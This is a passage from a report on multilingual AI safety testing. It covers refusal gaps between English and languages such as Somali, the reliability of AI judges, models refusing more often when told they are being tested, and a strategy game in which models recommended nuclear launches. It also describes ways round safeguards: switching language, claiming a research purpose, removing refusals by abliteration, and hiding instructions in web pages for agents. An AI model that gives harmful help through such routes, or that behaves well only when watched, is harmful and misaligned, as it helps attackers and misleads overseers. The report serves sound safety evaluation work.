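Dahir tested the same Llama model and three others on SomaliBench, which has 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. The judge could label an answer as a refusal, as harmful help, or as unclear if it was incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. Dahir also gave each model 50 harmless requests in Somali to see whether it could answer ordinary questions. The table gives percentages.

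| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Harmful help in Somali | Unclear in Somali | Helpful on harmless Somali requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 32 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 | 2 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 | 2 |

Llama's refusal rate was 93 percentage points lower in Somali than in English, but most of its Somali answers were useless, even to an attacker. It gave harmful help on 12% of the Somali requests, close to the 9.3% Gaikwad reported for the same model in other languages. Aya gave harmful help less often in Somali (4%) than in English (17%).

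Dahir reread all 30 harmful answers and found only nine coherent passages in Somali, all from Gemma, the model with the best Somali. Dahir did the translation checks, rereading and manual labelling alone, so a second Somali speaker might judge some answers differently.

SomaliBench also has separate categories for CBRN and cybersecurity, with 15 requests each. This puts it at level 2 for both weapons and cyber offence, a combination that AssurAI, KSAFE-MM and SalamahBench all lack. It is at level 0 for autonomy risk.

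### Models that are less safe in English

Larger commercial models do not all follow the same pattern. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek) in ten languages. They ran most models at several levels of randomness, giving 61 configurations, and gave each configuration every prompt ten times, which produced 1.9 million answers.

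A simple failure rate mixes up several causes, so the team separated them with a method from educational testing:

P(safe answer) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- θ is the model's general level of safety, and δ adjusts it for the language.
- β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, and γ is the general difficulty of the language.
- τ is any extra difficulty of that particular prompt in that language.
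- α measures how well the prompt separates safe models from unsafe ones.
- σ converts the result into a probability.

Suppose α is 1 and the model's safety exceeds the prompt's difficulty by 2. The chance of a safe answer is then 88%. If the prompt has a τ of 1 in Swahili, the chance falls to 73% in that language.

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Grok gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models showed the more familiar pattern and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. The 22 configurations come from only three model families, so the result is less general than it appears, but English was also the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations on a second dataset.

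Zhang and colleagues could not explain the reversal. It could partly arise because the prompts were written in English and work best in that language, a problem that also complicates the ROK-FORTRESS results. The team considers this unlikely because the second dataset used a different translation method. Another possible explanation is that the models had different safety training.

Most experiments translate a whole request, but bilingual people often mix languages. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, tested whether refusals depend on which part of an English request is in Chinese or Spanish. They compared versions of 190 harmful requests on four models:

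- GPT-5.4-mini refused almost everything, and its refusal rates differed by less than 2 points.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek had differences of about 5 points in three of four comparisons, but none held up after the team corrected for the number of tests.
- Mistral Small 4 had a difference of 13.7 points in Spanish, which did hold up.

A developer could therefore test Spanish and English separately and still miss a weakness in mixed requests, at least with some models.

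### Three ways to misread the results

**Weak fluency can look like safety.** In the agent test, the smaller model leaked sensitive information less often in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute, which analysed the Farsi results, attributed this to weaker skills in Farsi. The agents failed to use their tools more often in Farsi, and they tended to complete only part of the harmful tasks they started, while in English they tended to finish them. The institute expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. The HausaSafeLM results pointed to the same problem in Hausa.

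Grok gave unsafe answers more often in English than in the low-resource languages, and limited fluency doesn't fully explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues found that Grok had failed to understand the prompts in other languages in only 2.2% of answers, and the gap was still 6 to 9 points after they corrected for this.

**Automatic judges make more mistakes in many languages other than English.** In the institutes' chatbot test, the AI judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on at most 5% in English. The Japanese disagreement rate is larger than the safety gap the test was meant to measure. In one example, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked about a DNA test. The model gave warnings and then explained what to do. The judge accepted the answer because of the warnings, but the human annotator did not accept it.

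The automated judges did worse when grading agents, disagreeing with people 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the judge and the language. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Adan and colleagues note that no Indian institute took part, although Telugu and Hindi are Indian languages. The judges were usually too lenient, but both were stricter than people in Mandarin, so a single correction for all languages would not work.

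Newer judges may be better. Zhang and colleagues found substantial agreement between GPT-5.2 and people across ten languages (0.80 to 0.83 after correction for chance). But judges are more accurate on refusals than on harmful help, which matters most for weapons. Zhou and colleagues compared their main judge with people on 185 answers and found agreement of 0.92 on refusals and 0.78 on harmful help.

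**Translation can change what a request means.** In one of Zhang and colleagues' test items, a request about hot-wiring a car was mistranslated as one about warming a car. A model that answers this harmless question may wrongly be counted as failing the test. Native speakers checked 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found problems in 11%. Such errors badly distorted a few items but explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so they can't account for most differences between languages.

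### Models that know they are being tested

A model may also refuse more often because it recognises a test. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, studied this in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and English. They gave 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests to four open models, including Sarvam AI's Sarvam-M. They put a short note before each request and compared five versions of the note.

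When the note stated that the conversation was a formal safety test, refusals of harmful requests rose by 14.4 points in the Indic languages and 10.6 points in English. Weaker hints had smaller effects. Refusals rose by an average of 7.1 points across all six languages when the note mentioned a review by a safety team, and by 2.5 points when it mentioned logging to improve the service.

The note about a safety test also raised refusals in Indic languages to match those in English. If models recognise a test, it could therefore show no gap between the languages even if one exists in everyday use. Refusals of harmless requests in Indic languages also rose, from 6.9% to 11.3%, so some of the apparent gain in safety was general caution.

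This matters for tests such as IndicSafe, but the experiment does not show that their scores are too high. Garg and colleagues explicitly told the models about the test, which doesn't happen in an ordinary benchmark. They also used an AI judge whose agreement with a native speaker was much lower in Telugu (0.56) than in the other Indic languages (at least 0.85).

The result is also somewhat relevant to autonomy risk, because a system that behaves well only when observed would be hard to control. But a model that becomes more careful after someone mentions a safety test may just be responding to its instructions rather than hiding anything.

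### Do the results carry over to weapons and cyberattacks?

Zhang and colleagues found that models that were good at refusing one type of harmful request were generally good at refusing others. They required a single common factor to be 3 times as strong as the next one before treating safety as one trait. The ratio was 7.4 in their main dataset but only 3.3 in the second.

SomaliBench found similar results. Averaged over the four models, the gap in refusals between English and Somali was 73 points for CBRN and 70 for cybersecurity, almost the same as the average for all requests. These figures are rough because each category had only 15 requests. They also include unclear answers, so they do not measure how often the models gave dangerous help.

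But a model with a small average gap in Swahili across many harms could still have a larger gap for weapons. Zhang and colleagues found that the prompts with the highest τ, those that were unusually difficult in a particular language, were concentrated in theft, property crime and weapons.

Extending results from one language to another is riskier still. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) tested small open models on prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They measured how a model's internal state differs between harmful and harmless prompts in English, a difference that researchers associate with refusal, and calculated how much of that difference appeared in the other languages. It was less than 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Llama in Swahili, with about 27%.

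Oppong and colleagues measured internal states rather than answers, so a model might still refuse through some other mechanism. Their prompts are based on Do-Not-Answer, which has no weapons category. Still, their finding is consistent with Llama's low rate of refusals in Somali and suggests that a good result in English is weak evidence about Hausa, whatever the type of harm.

Test results on theft or hate speech cannot show how well the separate biology and cybersecurity filters on models such as Claude Fable work in Telugu.

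The test methods can also remove the most relevant requests. Zhou and colleagues started with 20 requests about chemical or biological harm, but only three remained in the final analysis, compared with 39 of 48 about cybercrime. An AI model had to confirm that each rewritten request kept its original meaning, and it often returned an empty reply for the chemical and biological ones. Those requests accounted for at least 105 of the 117 missing verdicts, so the model's own safeguards are a likely cause. Dahir had a similar but smaller problem when Claude declined to classify 34 of 800 answers. Researchers who want to test refusals about weapons may need human judges or special access to a model without such safeguards.

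ROK-FORTRESS avoids much of the guesswork because it tests CBRNE requests directly, but only in English and Korean.

### A nuclear decision in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) is a rare high-stakes comparison between languages. Nine models advised a fictional country on its last move in a strategy game. The country had nuclear weapons and its opponent did not, so a launch always guaranteed victory. Touchent varied whether the country was losing, level or already winning, and ran each situation 30 times per model in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

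Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched much less often in Japanese than in English, except when a launch was the only way to win. When the sides were level, it launched in 17% of Japanese runs and 93% of English runs. When its side was already winning, the rates were 0% and 40%, and when a launch was the only way to win, they were 90% and 97%. When Gemini Pro 3.1 was winning, it launched in 13% of Japanese runs and 53% of English runs. Language had no clear effect on five of the nine models, which launched in most runs in every language.

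Translation errors are unlikely to be the main cause. In a follow-up with Claude Sonnet, Touchent kept the prompt in English and changed only the language the model had to reason in. The launch rate fell from 93% with English reasoning to 37% with Japanese reasoning. The Japanese reasoning often included moral costs and loss of life, neither of which appeared in the prompt.

Touchent's experiment measures a model's own judgement in a game, whereas a misuse test measures whether it helps a user cause harm. Nobody in the game asks how to build or obtain a weapon, so a model that never launches in Japanese could still give dangerous instructions to a user who asked for them in Japanese. Touchent presented the decision as a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so the design avoids the refusals that other experiments count.

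## What the missing tests imply for misuse in other languages

A model that nobody has tested for weapons requests in Hausa or Bengali isn't necessarily more dangerous in those languages. The missing test only means that a weakness, if there is one, has probably gone unnoticed. For that weakness to put anyone at greater risk, all of the following have to be true:

- The model knows something dangerous.
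- It can express that knowledge usefully in the language.
- It refuses less often in that language than in English.
- Its answer adds to what the person could have found without it.
- The person could not get the same help in English or from another model.

If even one of these is false, the gap adds little or no risk.

### Knowledge, fluency and refusals

The strongest models have dangerous knowledge, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos 5.1, and many others have some too. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, announced a pilot test of 27 models in *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026). Its longer account, *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), reports that 15 of the 27 gave at least one answer about CBRNE that went beyond what is publicly available online. Nine gave technically accurate content that someone could act on. The sample ranged from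 models with 7 billion parameters to the largest flagship models, so a regional developer shouldn't assume its model lacks dangerous knowledge.

Poor fluency often keeps a model from helping with misuse, as with most of Llama's Somali answers in SomaliBench, but this protection is only temporary. How good an answer has to be also depends on its purpose. Garbled chemistry is useless, but *Guardrails Under Test* points out that a model can also help by settling someone's doubts or taking a violent plan seriously, and that small nudges add up over a long conversation. A model with mediocre Somali might be able to help in these ways.

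The experiments on refusals gave mixed results, so a developer has to measure the gap for each model and language.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests in English and 55% in language X. For every 1,000 such requests in X, it answers 400 more than it would at its English refusal rate. The table shows how many of these extra answers matter in two situations. All the figures are invented, and each percentage is a share of the row above.

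| | Poor answers, easy alternatives | Good answers, few alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Extra answers because of the refusal gap | 400 | 400 |
| Correct and understandable | 40 (10%) | 320 (80%) |
| Also better than what the user could find | 4 (10%) | 160 (50%) |
| Also unavailable in English or from another model | 1 (25%) | 120 (75%) |

The same gap of 40 percentage points leads to one useful extra answer or to 120.

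A small gap can also matter more than a large one. If the model refused 93% of requests in X, the gap would be only 2 points, or 20 extra answers. With good answers and few alternatives, six of them would matter:

20 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 6

That is six times as many as in the first column, even though the refusal gap is one-twentieth the size. A developer who ranked languages only by refusal gap could therefore fix the wrong language first.

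A low-resource language has little text for a model to learn from, which makes the model's answers worse. It also has little technical material online, so a correct answer is more likely to be better than anything the user could find. The first effect reduces the risk of misuse and the second increases it, and without measurements it is hard to know which is stronger.

The table also counts every answer equally. One answer about a pathogen could do more harm than the other 119 combined.

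### Local baselines and local controls

The Frontier Model Forum recommends building uplift baselines from web searches and reference works in the target language. These baselines should also account for the user's expertise, time, tools and other resources.

Measured uplift can depend heavily on the baseline. In a hypothetical uplift study, Bengali speakers attempt a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one. With Bengali web search alone, 10% succeed, and with search plus a chatbot, 25% do, an uplift of 15 percentage points. If the comparison group also had a translation tool and the English-language web, perhaps 22% would succeed, and the uplift would be only 3 points.

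Both baselines are realistic, because some users search only in Bengali while others would think to translate English pages. A study that reported only one figure would mislead readers about the other group.

Tech Against Terrorism used a cheaper method that needs no participants. An AI agent ran web searches equivalent to each prompt and collected what a competent person could find in a comparable time. The graders compared these search results with the model's answer. A team could repeat the searches in Bengali, with and without translation. This would show how much the model's answer adds to what is already on the web, but not whether a person could use it.

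Local conditions also affect how much harm an answer can do. Someone building a weapon needs materials, equipment and enough time to work unnoticed, as well as instructions. Where suppliers check every buyer, even good instructions may not be enough. The Forum mentions two such local conditions, weak controls on biological materials and the state of cyber security. For example, a description of a common software flaw is more dangerous in a country where many hospitals run outdated systems.

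These conditions depend on the place, not the language. People speak French in both Paris and Kinshasa, and English is the official language of Nigeria, so translating a test into more languages won't capture such differences. An evaluator has to vary the country separately, as ROK-FORTRESS did, and ask local experts what someone there could obtain.

### Would an attacker bother to switch languages?

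People who worry about language gaps argue that translation lets anyone exploit them, however few people speak the language. If a model answers harmful requests in Somali that it refuses in English, someone in London who speaks no Somali can translate a request into Somali and translate the answer back. The Frontier Model Forum adds that an attacker can switch language, dialect or script between parts of an attack, much as one can split a request between text and an image.

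The opposing argument is that a capable attacker has easier options than switching languages, and the pilot offers good evidence for it. Its prompts were all in English, and models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose but 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be doing research. That 25-point difference is larger than the 10 to 15 points between English and other languages in the safety institutes' chatbot test, although the two tests measured different things.

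An attacker can also download an open model whose refusals someone has already removed, a process called abliteration. The pilot included two such models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, researchers have cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about 1% for less than $200.

This argument is strong but has limits. The most capable models are closed, so nobody can download them and remove their safeguards. *Guardrails Under Test* cites a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, a large open Chinese model. The version served by its developer completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. Removing a model's refusals can also make it less capable, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is too large to run on a home computer. A language gap in a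 leading closed model's safeguards could therefore give an attacker help that no open model can match.

It is unclear whether the leading closed models have such a gap for weapons. ROK-FORTRESS found that they were more cautious in Korean, but few weapons tests exist in other languages.

Many attackers also have little technical skill. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have historically favoured cheap, accessible and reliable technologies, and that many predicted AI threats remain hypothetical. *Guardrails Under Test* accepts most of this reasoning but replies that a model stripped of its safeguards and run on a private computer fits that description well. An ordinary chatbot app on a phone fits it even better, because the user doesn't have to install or maintain a model. The app's behaviour in Hausa therefore matters a great deal for someone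 comfortable only in that language.

The Forum warns that an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document that someone else's AI agent will read, and that screening designed mainly for English may miss them in another language. The argument about alternatives doesn't work for these attacks either, because the attacker needs to influence the agent the victim has chosen and can't use an open model instead. A weakness in any language the agent can read affects all its users, including those who write to it only in English.

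The language of a test therefore matters least when an open model is good enough for a skilled attacker. This exception is large, but it doesn't justify leaving other languages untested.

### Tech Against Terrorism's two rounds of tests

Tech Against Terrorism's pilot was deliberately easy for the models. It covered 26 of the organisation's 151 types of terrorist misuse and asked each question once, with no follow-up after a refusal. About a third of the answers still gave usable help beyond what an ordinary web search would provide. In 15% of cases, the model began with a refusal or warning and then supplied the content anyway. The safety institutes saw similar behaviour in Malay and Swahili, so this weakness isn't limited to low-resource languages.

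The results also varied widely by topic. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons.

Falcon3, from a regional developer, the Technology Innovation Institute, ranked among the safest models, alongside Claude. But the institute would need to repeat the test in Arabic to know whether Falcon3 is equally safe for many of the people it was built for.

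The second round, in October 2026, covered more than 130 models and hundreds of requests. *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (CBS News, 2026) reported that three in five models failed. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

This rule is strict, and probably should be for such subjects, but it means that very different models can all fail. If 300 of the requests concerned mass-casualty subjects and a model gave a complete answer to 0.5% of such requests, its chance of failing would be 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78%. A model that answered everything would also fail. All the models with their refusals removed failed, so the overall failure rate also depends on how many of them were in the sample.

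In *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026), The Express Tribune reports that Llama-3.1-8B scored 97 out of 100 in its original form and about 3 after its safeguards were removed. In Gaikwad and Dahir's experiments, the unmodified model gave harmful help on roughly a tenth of non-English requests. The requests and scoring differ, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but removing this model's safeguards clearly does far more damage than translating a request. The score of 97 is also weak evidence that the model is safe in Somali.

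Tech Against Terrorism had planned to compare languages after the pilot, but no language comparison from the October round is known. The Express Tribune does not name the language of the prompts, but CBS News quotes the opening of some in English, so at least part of the test was probably in English. Neither round can therefore show whether terrorists would get more help in another language.

### Recorded cases

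Tech Against Terrorism has also counted more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. AI didn't necessarily cause those deaths, since some attackers would have succeeded without it. The organisation's published summary doesn't list the languages used.

McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports that a group aligned with Al Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. Most people in India speak a language other than English at home, but there is no confirmed information about whether the group wrote to ChatGPT in English, Hindi, Urdu or another language.

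The German broadcaster DW lists attacks and foiled plots involving AI in Israel, Finland, France and Austria, as well as in the United States and Canada. It notes that security agencies often don't release details of how the suspects used AI. But court files increasingly include suspects' chat logs, so researchers could record the language of each conversation as cases come to trial.

The most detailed evidence comes from north-east Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram. Both of the group's main factions used AI for weapons support, tactical planning, operational security and post-mission reviews, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. ADF Magazine names ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek among the tools and quotes Juelich's finding that users got around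 some of the safeguards. Juelich told AFP, in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that dedicated units worked with AI and arranged training in using chatbots.

The languages the members used with the chatbots are unconfirmed. One former member described typing or speaking a question and getting a detailed answer. English, Hausa, Kanuri and Arabic are all plausible. If the members used English, they got past the safeguards that developers test most, and a Hausa weapons test would have made little difference. If they used Hausa or Kanuri, this would be a serious example of harmful misuse in a language that safety testing neglects. The case can't count as evidence for either possibility until the language is known.

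It is also weak evidence about weapons of mass destruction. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that Boko Haram's use of AI has remained conventional, although some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons. Former members can describe only what they saw before they left, so much of their testimony probably concerns older models.

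The Nigerian and Indian cases both involve ordinary commercial chatbots. The Express Tribune reports that Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence of terrorist groups using the models it tested in October, apart from one extremist chatbot. Capable attackers may well move to models without safeguards, but so far this is mostly a prediction.

AI companies could find out more easily than anyone else which languages people use when they misuse AI, because they hold the conversations. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner in *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* that the relevant information is scattered among companies, intelligence agencies and independent researchers. Companies could name the language in their misuse reports without revealing anything about the method.

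Juelich also co-authored *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), a Belfer Center paper that examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first such attack and describes two hypothetical scenarios. The abstract does not mention language, so it supports neither side of the dispute over language gaps. It would be useful to add a prediction about the attacker's language, which could later be checked against chat logs.
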